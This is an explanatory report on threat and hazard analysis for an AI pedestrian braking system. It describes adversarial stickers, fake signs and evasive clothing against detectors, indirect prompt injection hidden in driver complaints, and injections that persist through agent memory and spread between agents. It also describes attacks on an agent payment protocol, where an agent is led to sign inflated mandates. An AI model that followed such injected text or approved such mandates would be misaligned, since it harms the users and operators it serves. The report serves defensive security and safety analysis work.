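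In a physical attack, the attacker changes something the camera will film. This is harder, because the attacker can't adjust every pixel and has to print a strong pattern on a small part of the scene. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) notes that the pattern must also keep working as the light, distance and viewing angle change. Attackers prepare for this by randomly resizing and rotating the pattern while they compute it.

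Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can calculate which changes to the input lower the score. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, but can either query the model with many variations of an input and observe the answers, or compute a pattern on a public model and hope it also works on the target.

### Altered signs and production cars

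Eykholt and colleagues made physical attacks widely known in 2018, when they put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign and a neural network classified it as a speed limit sign. They tested research models, so they did not show whether the stickers would work on a production car.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried this attack and two later ones on four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They rebuilt all three attacks because none of the original teams had published its code. They computed the patterns on two public detectors and attached them to stop signs and 25 mph signs to try to hide them. Not every car recognises both signs, so there were 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign. They tested each combination by driving past the sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof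 of a car park on sunny afternoons.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two worked every time, both on stop signs in the same car, and one of them was the 2018 attack. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for patterns transferred between models. The overall rate understates the risk to the owner of that one car, even if it could reassure a carmaker.

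Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after seeing it for one second, even when it had been out of sight for a minute, and deleted it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, the attacker has to prevent recognition every time the car could recognise it. Suppose there are ten such moments on the approach, each independent of the others, and the stickers defeat recognition 90% of the time at each. The sign then stays hidden on only 0.9^10, or about 35%, of approaches. The car has to recognise a fake sign only once, so even if it does so just 10% of the time at each moment, the sign enters the memory on about 65% of approaches.

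A later test of fake signs fits this reasoning. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or a logo but that a detector identifies as a road sign. They drove two production cars of different brands past the pictures ten times per scenario, again on a sunny afternoon. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning. The researchers had no access to the cars' software and had computed the pictures on a public model.

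The pictures work because people and detectors rely on different features. When Ma and colleagues left the word "STOP" out of a picture, only 19% of people recognised it as a stop sign, but the detector still did so in 82% of images. When they left out the sign's shape instead, the detector's rate fell to 62%. One defence, which looks for suspicious patches, cut the attack's success to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. Another preserved 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the attacks through.

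The 97% figure measures how often the car's display was wrong, not how often the car manoeuvred wrongly. Needless emergency stops occurred only in a simulator, where the car stopped in all ten runs. Three older kinds of fake sign caused no stops there, which the researchers attribute to their short range. In a separate outdoor comparison, a detector recognised one of the older fake signs from only about 15 metres away, and the new one from as far as 30 metres.

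The same asymmetry could affect the braking function, depending on how its software uses detections. If one confident detection is enough to brake, a false pedestrian is easier to create than a real one is to hide. If the software waits for several detections in a row, false braking becomes harder to cause, but a real pedestrian becomes easier to hide.

### Clothes that hide their wearer

Patterned clothing has become much better at evading detectors, at least those not used in cars. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, made one outfit that evaded an undefended detector 96% of the time in physical tests. It also evaded each of nine defended versions of the detector more than 64% of the time. Many of the defences were designed for small patches, and the researchers found that enlarging a patch could defeat them. *AdvTiles*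 (2026) reports a camouflage pattern that succeeded more than 90% of the time at most angles around the wearer. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, so a busy pattern alone doesn't explain the result.

None of these figures measures the chance that a car hits somebody, as the test conditions in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) show. The researchers filmed a person who stood still and faced the camera, using a phone inside a car that approached from 20 metres at about 7 km/h. The approach takes about ten seconds at that speed but only 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs at least 12 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard, so a patch can affect whether the car stops in time only if it hides the person from further away than that.

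Motive should also affect the rating. The jacket endangers its wearer most, so few attackers would wear it themselves, although someone could sell it to people who don't know what it does. A prankster could more plausibly use a picture that detectors mistake for a pedestrian, sticking it on the back of a van to make the cars behind brake for no reason. The two threats need separate entries because they have different sources and victims.

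### Why a language model can follow its data

A carmaker might well use a language model in work related to a braking function, even though the function itself contains none. Suppose the model reads drivers' complaints about the braking function, summarises each one and sorts it into "possible fault" or "driver error".

The developer writes instructions for the task, and the software joins them to the text of a complaint and passes everything to the model as one sequence of tokens. The model then predicts what follows, one token at a time. It has no separate channels for instructions and data. If a complaint contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it, because the sentence affects the prediction in the same way as the developer's words.

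In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types an instruction into the chat, perhaps to get a discount or see the developer's hidden instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a complaint, and the user is usually a victim. For example, an employee who asks for a summary of complaints may never see the instruction, because the attacker can write it in white text on a white background.

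Many security engineers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against the comparison in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that databases distinguish commands from data, so developers can send the two separately and the database will never execute the data. Current language models make no such distinction, so an equivalent fix would have nothing to enforce. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

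David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its special permissions tricks it into using them on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce how often the trick works and how much damage it does.

This argument is based on the design of current models and isn't a proof, so "may never" is about the strongest claim it supports. Somebody might build a model that tracks where each token came from and can't follow instructions from the wrong source. Training a model to prefer its developer's instructions, or marking the complaint as data, makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the complaint but doesn't rule it out.

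The difference matters most when an attacker can try repeatedly. In the chatbot test by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, two fixes of this kind reduced the success rate of hostile prompts from 80% to 15%. If each attempt independently has a 15% chance, an attacker who sends ten emails has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85^10) that at least one works, which is the same chance a single attempt had before the fixes. The fixes help more if somebody notices the failed attempts, which is one reason the NCSC recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs. Blocking known phrases helps little, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

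### Where the trust boundary goes

A data flow diagram of the complaints system would show complaints flowing from the driver, an external entity, to a process containing the language model. An engineer would normally draw a trust boundary across that flow and put a check there. For an ordinary web form, the check can reject anything that isn't a valid date or part number. But a complaint is free text, and a legitimate one may describe an instruction, as in "The garage told me to ignore the warning." No check can reliably tell such a description from an actual instruction.

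The untrusted text therefore crosses the boundary and mixes with the developer's instructions inside the process, where the diagram shows no boundary and the model enforces none. To correct the diagram, the team should treat every flow of text into the model as a possible flow of commands, including flows from its own document stores if outsiders can write to them. It should also draw another trust boundary at the model's output, and trust that output no more than the least trusted text the model has read.

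The second correction leads to the useful design rule that a model reading a party's text should have only that party's privileges. David C passes on this suggestion from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A driver can't close the carmaker's fault reports, so a model that has just read a driver's complaint shouldn't be able to close them either. Ordinary software has to enforce the rule, because text that can get a model to close a report can also get it to ignore the rule.

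### From a wrong output to an action

So far, the worst the complaints model can do is write a misleading summary, which an employee might catch. An agent can operate other programs, called tools, and its output can take effect before anybody reads it. If the carmaker lets the model close fault reports, order replacement cameras and select pictures for the next training set, a hidden sentence in a complaint could trigger any of these actions. The NCSC advises assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

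Stored memory makes an injection last. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could read an injected complaint, note that reports from a certain garage are unreliable, and disregard them for months after the complaint is gone. Injections can also pass between agents when one agent's output becomes another's input. Even if the agent that reads complaints has no tools, and the agent with tools reads only the first one's summaries, an injected instruction can survive in a summary and reach the second agent.

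Agents that shop for people have much more direct access to money. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analysed version 0.2 of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for such purchases. The protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. The researchers assumed that nobody could forge a signature and looked for ways to get a valid signature on something the user didn't want.

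In one attack, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A helper agent is meant to flag any proposed payment mandate that exceeds the user's request, but an update to its instructions has made it accept deviations that the context seems to justify. A dishonest merchant states in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorisation, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming who gets the money. The agent copies the range into the mandate, and the helper accepts the merchant's explanation. The user sees an expected price of $50 and no warning, and approves. The merchant charges $80, and every signature is valid.

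Each step depends on the one before it, and none requires breaking into the user's account. The proposed remedies address each step. A fixed rule outside the model should compare the mandate with the user's limit, merchant text should never count as a reason to raise that limit, and the approval screen should show the exact maximum. The first remedy alone would have stopped the attack, because the rule would have rejected an $80 mandate against a $50 limit regardless of the explanation.

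A second attack exploits tool names. A camera shop and its competitor sell through the same payments platform, where agents can reach tools on several servers. The competitor runs one of these servers and registers a price tool there under a name that closely resembles the real tool's. Some of the shopping agent's requests then go to the competitor's server, which collects transaction numbers. Nobody notices because the server also returns correct prices. The competitor then uses the transaction numbers to call functions meant for another role in the payment. Aviv and colleagues ran their attacks on a system they had built, because no complete public deployment existed. The attacks are therefore possible under the protocol, but it is unknown how many real shops would be vulnerable.

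### OWASP's list and MAESTRO's layers

OWASP's *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* (2025) lists threats by what goes wrong with the agent. It has separate entries for memory poisoning, tool misuse and the poisoning of messages between agents, which correspond to the memory, tools and messaging that turn a model into a system of agents. Analysts can use the list as they use OWASP's other catalogues.

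MAESTRO, a framework from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, starts from the system instead and divides it into seven layers. The table applies these layers to the complaints agent.

| MAESTRO layer | What it covers | Example threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | The model follows a sentence hidden in a complaint |
| 2. Data operations | Documents, search indexes and memory | A false note about a garage stays in memory |
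| 3. Agent frameworks | Software that turns outputs into tool calls | A complaint changes which fault report the agent closes |
| 4. Deployment infrastructure | Servers and networks | An intruder takes over the agent's server |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | No log shows which complaint led to an action |
| 6. Security and compliance | Permissions and policies | The agent can approve training pictures, which its job doesn't require |
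| 7. Agent ecosystem | Other agents and outside tools | A garage's agent sends false repair reports |

The layers help analysts remember the logs and the outside tools, but an attack rarely stays in one layer. The false note about the garage enters through a complaint, persists in layer 2, influences the model in layer 1 and causes harm through a tool call in layer 3. Aviv and colleagues needed their own rules for assigning such attacks to a layer. For example, they put a poisoned tool description in layer 7 because it alters an outside tool, and poisoned shopping text in layer 1 because it exploits the model's response.

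They then scored 48 threats with an OWASP formula for agents:

score = (ordinary severity + agent factors) ÷ 2 × 0.97

Ordinary severity is a standard security rating from 0 to 10. The agent factors add up to a score on the same scale, with up to one point each for things like tool use, memory and contact with other agents. The two scores are averaged, then multiplied by 0.97 because these attacks were demonstrations rather than known crimes. Poisoned shopping text scored (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, which counts as high. Eight raters applied the same rules to a sample of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings matched the original severity band.

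That agreement shows that people can apply the formula consistently, but it doesn't show that the formula ranks threats sensibly. A threat with the maximum ordinary severity of 10 and no agent factors scores only about 4.9, or medium. A carmaker that used the formula for everything would tend to rank a plain server break-in lower just because no agent was involved. The formula is better for comparing agent threats with each other.

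### Whether STRIDE can find these threats

Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, call methods like STRIDE insufficient for agents because they often miss risks that cross layers or emerge from an agent's behaviour. They recommend MAESTRO instead, which Ken Huang created. Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRIDE*, keep STRIDE's six categories and add a seventh for attacks specific to agents, including prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. They trained models to find all seven in diagrams, using about 1,200 automatically generated examples. The models produce seven labels because they were trained to, so their output is not evidence that an analyst using the original six would miss anything.

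The six categories can describe most of what could happen to the complaints agent. Hiding a sentence in the text the model works from is tampering. If the agent then closes a report for a driver who couldn't close it themselves, that is elevation of privilege. An agent that poses as a garage's agent is spoofing, and a missing log allows repudiation. It remains uncertain whether the categories lead people to think of these threats in the first place.

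Aviv and colleagues tested something close to this. They had a language-model tool called STRIDE-GPT analyse the payment protocol once for each of five system designs. A second language model compared its output with the 48 threats the researchers had found using MAESTRO, and the researchers checked every match it proposed.

| What the threat corrupts | Threats | Found fully | Found partly | Missed |
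|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text an agent works from | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Who appears to have signed | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Software and other things the system relies on | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The state of the transaction | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Records of who did what | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 19 | 13 | 16 |

STRIDE-GPT at least partly identified two thirds of the threats, so the claim that STRIDE can't handle agents is too strong. It missed the other third, so STRIDE alone is a poor choice. Surprisingly, it found the lowest share of threats involving records of who did what, although STRIDE has a whole category for repudiation. It found a higher share of threats involving manipulated text, the most typical threat to a language model. Finding some of the missed threats may require more knowledge of payments than of agents.

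The comparison favours MAESTRO in one respect, because it supplied the reference list of threats. However, none of STRIDE-GPT's 124 entries described a threat missing from that list. STRIDE-GPT may also have been helped by receiving the description of the protocol's stages and security requirements that the researchers had developed for their own analysis. One automated run per design is weak evidence of what a team of people would find. Human analysts might do better, or they might miss an obvious threat, as happened with a STRIDE-based method that recorded no prompt injection in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' email system.

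A team that already uses STRIDE can probably keep it, but it needs a diagram that shows the agent's memory, its tools and the other agents that send it messages. For each part, the team can then ask whose text could reach the model through it and what the model can do after reading that text.

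## How hazard analysis is applied to an AI system

A hazard analysis of the braking function begins with unacceptable outcomes, such as the death of a pedestrian or of someone in the car behind. The analysts then work back to the conditions that could cause them. An attacker may create those conditions, but they can also arise when every part works and nobody intends harm.

*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) distinguishes top-down methods, which start from a known effect and look for causes, from bottom-up methods, which start from a known cause and look for effects. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, recommends or requires a combination of the two, depending on the level of risk. Even in a bottom-up method, the team uses the unacceptable outcomes to decide which effects to worry about.

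### Two braking failures under ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, the team lists the ways a function could malfunction and combines each with a driving situation. "The function fails to brake" and "a person is crossing in front of the car" together make one hazardous event. The team then rates the event on three scales, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains:

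- Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently) and measures how often cars get into the driving situation.
- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether an average driver could avoid the harm. At C3, the driver has little or no chance.

The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. The standard has a lookup table for this, but adding the three numbers gives the same result:

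E + S + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A

Ordinary quality management (QM) is enough if the sum is 6 or less, or if any scale is rated zero. Exposure measures how common the situation is, not the malfunction, because the team assumes that the malfunction happens. The level then determines how rigorously engineers must work to prevent the malfunction.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) rates both failures for a very similar function. SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that uses a neural network and runs only in a simulator. The paper describes severity and controllability in words. The table converts those descriptions into classes for the carmaker's function and adds plausible exposure ratings.

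| | Failure to brake | Braking for no reason |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A person crosses in front of the car | Another car follows closely |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| Severity | S3, a high risk of death | S3, possibly fatal |
| Controllability | C1, the driver can brake | C3, the driver cannot counteract it |
| Sum | 8 | 10 |
| Level | B | D |

Failing to brake is more likely to kill somebody than needless braking, but it gets a less strict level because the driver can still brake, as in a car without the function. A driver can do nothing when the car suddenly stops on a fast road, so needless braking would get level C even if the team rated its severity only S2. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) likewise lists some types of needless braking under C and some under D.

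The level B for failure to brake depends on the driver watching the road. If the carmaker used the same detector in a driverless car, controllability would go from C1 to C3 and the level from B to D, even though the detector would be no worse. Controllability may be nearly as poor with a driver who has come to rely on the function and is looking at a phone.

The team writes a safety goal for every event with a level from A to D and derives all later safety requirements from these goals. SMIRK's developers put their two goals in one sentence, which requires the system to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. These goals conflict, because a detector that reports uncertain detections will miss fewer pedestrians but cause more unnecessary braking.

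Rare situations get low levels even when they are deadly. A fatal event that no driver could control gets only an A if the situation is rated E1 (1 + 3 + 3 = 7). *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) describes this problem for an emergency manoeuvre meant for such situations, and concludes that the levels could not determine its safety goals. The exposure rating also depends on how finely the team divides up driving situations. If it splits "a person crosses in the dark" into ten narrower situations, each may get a lower exposure rating, although the road is just as dangerous.

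### Language models as raters

A carmaker may need thousands of these ratings, so a language model that could produce them would save a lot of work. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses from real automotive projects. The test used 1,000 of the 3,000 cases collected, and the models received three worked examples with each case. All the cases concern one malfunction, unintended acceleration.

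The models were poor at assigning levels. The best macro-F1, a score that weights rare and common levels equally and is 1 for perfect answers, was 0.261. Controllability was the hardest of the three ratings, with a best score of 0.216. On that rating, a short set of fixed rules based only on whether a driver was present and how close the other road user was beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

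In one case, a car was slowing down from 40 km/h as a person crossed 33 metres ahead. Even at a steady 40 km/h, the car would have taken about three seconds to reach the person, so the driver had time to react. The engineers rated the event E4 for exposure, S3 for severity and C1 for controllability, which gives level B. The model gave the same ratings for exposure and severity but rated controllability C3, which gives level D, a level that no case in the collection has.

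That mistake would cost the carmaker money. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, and it became more common when the researchers told the models to write out their reasoning first. The share of events at levels A to C that the models rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Overall accuracy can hide this because so many of the cases really are QM. The most accurate combination, which got 53.3% of the levels right, included a model that wrote out its reasoning.

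The models Wu and colleagues tested were nearly perfect at listing who was at risk. For the chain of causes leading to the event, the best score was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly because the models left out details such as a downhill road or the distance to the car ahead. These scores only partly support the paper's claim that the models were generally good at describing hazardous events. The engineers' labels are also open to doubt. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of them, but they were checking existing analyses, which is easier than producing the same rating independently.

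### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. If the network misses a man in a dark coat at dusk while every component works, the team has no malfunction to rate. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers this failure, which fits none of NIST's four kinds of threat source. The standard addresses harm from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough. It also covers misuse the carmaker could reasonably foresee, such as the driver with the phone, but explicitly excludes attacks.

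In ISO 21448's terms, a network that detects people poorly when contrast is low has a functional insufficiency. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour, such as low sun shining into the camera. The same weakness may never appear at noon, when the sun is high.

Borg and colleagues describe a process in which the team starts with the possible consequences. If the risk is unacceptable, the team looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun, and considers how the function would respond to each. If a response is not good enough, the team changes the function, perhaps by adding a radar, and repeats the analysis. Engineers then test the function in the dangerous scenarios they know about, search for others, and estimate how likely the car is to meet any that remain.

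The standard borrows severity, exposure and controllability from ISO 26262. It also requires acceptance criteria, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of a maximum crash rate for each class of severity. Such a limit can be turned into a target for one triggering condition:

rate of missed braking in low sun = rate of meeting a pedestrian in low sun × chance of a miss when that happens

Suppose the carmaker accepts one such miss in ten million kilometres, and a car encounters a pedestrian in its path against low sun once in 100,000 kilometres. The function may then miss at most one in a hundred of these pedestrians. The carmaker needs many pictures of people against low sun to test whether the network meets this demanding target.

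The calculation works only for conditions that somebody has thought of. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the research, says that identifying every insufficiency and every triggering condition is practically impossible. The team therefore needs a rule for when to stop searching, and the review recommends stopping when risk is as low as reasonably practicable. But it also says that finding a better way to estimate this kind of risk is a task for future research, so a team may not know how far it is from that point.

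### Failure modes and failure rates

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), one of the oldest methods, works from the bottom up. Engineers list the parts of a system, the ways each part could fail and the effects of each failure. They often score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to rank the failures.

This works well for the camera. Its image sensor can stop working, which leaves the function without pictures, and the manufacturer can test thousands of sensors to find out how often they fail. The next part on the list is the neural network. Its most important failure mode is "misses a pedestrian", and the engineer has to enter a rate for it.

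Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains why that entry is a problem. Hardware fails at random, at rates engineers can measure, but software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and can be removed only by changing it. Machine learning adds another difficulty, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

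A team that treats a neural network like a sensor can underestimate how often it will miss the same pedestrian repeatedly. SMIRK's requirements allow the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. If misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in five successive pictures would be 0.07^5, about 1.7 in a million. But five pictures taken within half a second show the same person in the same clothes and light, so if the network misses them in one, it will probably miss them in the next. SMIRK therefore has a separate requirement that, in 99% of sequences of five pictures, the network must miss a pedestrian no more than once.

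Duplication, the usual remedy for unreliable hardware, fails for the same reason. A second camera can take over when the first one breaks, but a second copy of the network misses the same man. Every car of that type also uses the same model file, so a weakness in it affects all of them.

Khlaaf concludes that FMEA and similar hardware techniques are unsuitable for AI systems, partly because they focus on individual parts and miss failures that arise between them. This conclusion is a little too broad for a system that also contains a camera, a cable and brakes. The carmaker can use FMEA for that hardware and list the network's failure modes alongside the hardware's, as long as it doesn't assign the network a constant failure rate and multiply that rate with the others.

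### HAZOP and its guide words

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find how a plant could depart from its design. A team of experts divides the plant into nodes, such as pipes, and combines an attribute of each node, such as its flow, with guide words like "no", "more" and "late". Each combination describes a deviation, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and ways to prevent it.

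The guide words carry over easily to the data that the network sends to the braking software:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No box around a person on the road | The car does not brake |
| More | More boxes than people | The car brakes for no reason |
| Part of | The box covers only the person's upper body | The software misjudges the distance |
| Other than | The network marks a shadow instead of the person | The car reacts to the wrong place |
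| Late | The box arrives half a second late | At 50 km/h, the car travels another 7 metres before it brakes |

The cause of a missing bounding box is harder for the team to find than the cause of "no flow" in a chemical plant, which is usually a closed valve or an empty tank. The box may be missing because of pictures that an annotator labelled two years earlier, and no diagram of the car includes the annotator.

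In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) analyse hazards at three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the inside of the model. They tried this on an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera and a neural network. At system level, they applied the guide word "no" to the camera data and identified the hazard that the robot drifts off course. One remedy was a backup acoustic guidance system. At development level, they applied "wrong" to the labels and identified low accuracy. They call this a latent hazard, because a wrong label can't damage anything until it affects what the robot does.

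They also added guide words for machine learning, such as "incapable" for data that nobody can label and "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered. For the carmaker, the older guide word "part of" may be the most useful. Applied to the labelling, it covers the case where annotators draw boxes around only some kinds of pedestrian and leave out, for example, people pushing bicycles.

The analysis becomes less detailed as it moves inside the model. One entry there lists "wrong outputs" as the latent hazard, too few layers as the cause and more layers as the remedy, which would be little help to an engineer whose network fails to detect people in dark coats. Qi and colleagues let a team skip this level if it has dealt with every hazard at the higher levels. They link hazards on different levels partly by matching guide words, and acknowledge that this fails when experts choose different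 words for the same thing. They did not compare their version with an ordinary HAZOP of the same robot, so it is unknown how many more hazards the extra levels reveal.

### STPA and the command to brake

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for practitioners. STPA is based on the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, whether or not a part has failed. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the braking function, one hazard is that the car is closer to a person in its path than its stopping distance. The network's inability to detect people pushing bicycles is a cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, because it is a property of one part rather than a state of the whole car.

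The analysis has four steps. The team begins by listing the losses it wants to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system. It then draws the control loops:

braking software → brakes → movement of the car → camera → neural network → braking software

The braking software is a controller, which bases its commands on a process model, a picture of the situation that it updates from feedback. When the network misses a pedestrian, the process model shows an empty road, for which not braking is the correct response. The driver is a second controller, with their own process model of the same road.

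In the third step, the team goes through each command and looks for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) lists four ways this can happen.

| How the command is unsafe | Example for the command to brake |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A person is in the car's path and no command goes out |
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard | The road is clear and a lorry is following closely |
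| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The command goes out when the car can no longer stop in time |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The person disappears below the edge of the picture and the software releases the brakes |

The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about. Some of these loss scenarios involve a broken part or a poor detector, but others do not. Suppose the function starts to brake, and the startled driver touches the accelerator. The software interprets this as the driver taking over and cancels the braking. The car hits the pedestrian even though the network detected the pedestrian and the software followed its specification. An engineer who goes through the parts one by one with FMEA would be unlikely to find this scenario, because no part has failed.

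### STPA on three AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines how well STPA suits AI by applying it to three very different systems. The first uses linear regression, a simple statistical formula, to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. In the second, a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without human involvement. In the third, artists who draw storyboards for videos use image generators. The researchers drew nine control diagrams, three for each system, and used what they learned to develop a guideline called PHASE.

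The sepsis alarm best shows what the method adds. One hazard was that a doctor misdiagnoses the baby. An audit of the formula might find its accuracy acceptable, but a doctor who trusts the alarm too much, or misunderstands why it went off, can still order the wrong test. The analyst can find this hazard only by examining the data, the formula and the doctor together. In all three cases, the researchers also found that feedback between teams was missing. The developers of an image generator, for example, often use a dataset that other people collected years before, and have no way to tell those people about its problems.

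The four steps needed little change, but the researchers had to adapt what went into them. They counted losses of privacy and creativity along with deaths and injuries. They drew the system boundaries around developing and using a model, because developers choose the data and design but do not control what the model learns. They also found that a program's place in the diagram can change. If a hospital lets doctors ignore the sepsis alarm, the alarm is feedback to the doctors, but if they are required to act on it, the alarm in effect controls them.

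Another adaptation is for systems whose abilities change after the analysis. Retraining or a new use can make old safeguards inadequate even though no part has failed. Rismani and colleagues say that traditional STPA, which was developed for systems with fixed abilities, does not usually account for this. The carmaker would face this problem with every update of the detector. An update that improves the average score could still make the network worse at detecting people in wheelchairs, without any change to the control diagram.

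The study provides only limited evidence for STPA. The lead author carried out all three analyses, colleagues and outside experts checked them, and nobody analysed the same systems with another method. The results show that a careful analyst can use STPA to get sensible findings about AI systems, but not that it finds more than HAZOP would. The researchers acknowledge that the outcome depends on the analyst's views and choices, and recommend that several people do the analysis and compare their lists. They also point out that STPA represents every relationship as control and feedback, which suits a brake better than two colleagues who make a decision together.

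### What gets in the way at work

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic interviewed eight people who deal with the risks of complex systems, including the safety lead of a self-driving car company, for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022). They found that teams used formal hazard analysis methods mainly in regulated industries. Elsewhere, people regarded hazard analysis as slow and had little reason to do it. Some organisations avoided looking for hazards because they feared they could later be held responsible for knowing about any they had recorded.

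The people who did analyse hazards mostly recorded them in spreadsheets, which they had to update by hand whenever the product changed. One had tried a new method of their own at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for its schedule. Another described a designer whose colleagues left him out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", though someone in that role might know how drivers react when a car brakes by itself.

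Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. The researchers approached 37 people, mostly through personal contacts, and suspect that some declined because talking about known risks can create legal liability. If so, the companies with the most to hide are probably missing from the sample. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that an AI company without a structured method start by having one or two people try STPA on a single problem, then decide whether to go further.

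### Limiting the analysis to a domain

Any hazard analysis needs a limited scope, and for cars the usual limit is the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a function is meant to work. SMIRK's domain consists of single-lane country roads with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. The car drives at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues chose such a narrow domain so that they could complete the safety argument, but the argument still includes 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

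Low sun lies outside SMIRK's domain, so the hazard analysis doesn't need to cover it. The domain should also affect the ratings. Needless braking is dangerous mainly because a car behind could hit the braking car, but SMIRK's domain includes no following cars, so the high severity rating makes sense only if the team was thinking of ordinary roads.

A car can still encounter low sun after the carmaker has excluded it from the domain, so the carmaker has to make sure that either the function or the driver detects when the function has left its domain. SMIRK has a component that compares each picture with the training data and prevents braking if the picture differs too much. This reduces needless braking for odd objects, but it may also prevent braking for a real pedestrian who looks unlike anyone in the training data.

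Khlaaf proposes to define such domains for AI systems in general. Each would cover the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise, the assets, and characteristics such as age or disability that can make some people more likely to be harmed. Analysts would look for hazards in every category, including those that seem harmless. This would make the search systematic, but analysts would still lack a way to rate the hazards they found. In a sample entry, Khlaaf estimates that a language model will produce harmfully biased text with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1, and leaves methods for determining such likelihoods to later research.

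Hazard analysis is harder for general-purpose models. Khlaaf argues that such a model has too many uses for anyone to assess its risks as a whole, and recommends assessing each intended use separately. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular design of aircraft rather than aircraft in general. Rismani and colleagues also narrowed the scope of their analysis of the image generators. "Use of the platform" was too vague to analyse, so they limited the analysis to making and publishing a storyboard, where they could identify who chooses the prompt, what the filters block and who decides to publish.

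Hazard analysis works for whoever puts the model to a particular use. A carmaker that uses a language model to sort drivers' complaints can write down what goes in, what may come out and who reads it. The company that trained the model cannot do the same because it doesn't know most of the uses in advance. It can forbid some uses in its terms and try to block others, but a request to summarise a complaint about brakes looks much the same whether the summary goes to an engineer who will check it or to a program that closes the case.

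## Where threat identification and hazard analysis differ

A security team's list of threats to a braking function could have few entries in common with a safety team's list of hazards for the same function. Five differences in how the teams work explain most of the mismatch.

| | Threat identification | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Assets, such as the model file and the training images | People, property and the environment |
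| Direction of harm | From the surroundings to the system | From the system to its surroundings |
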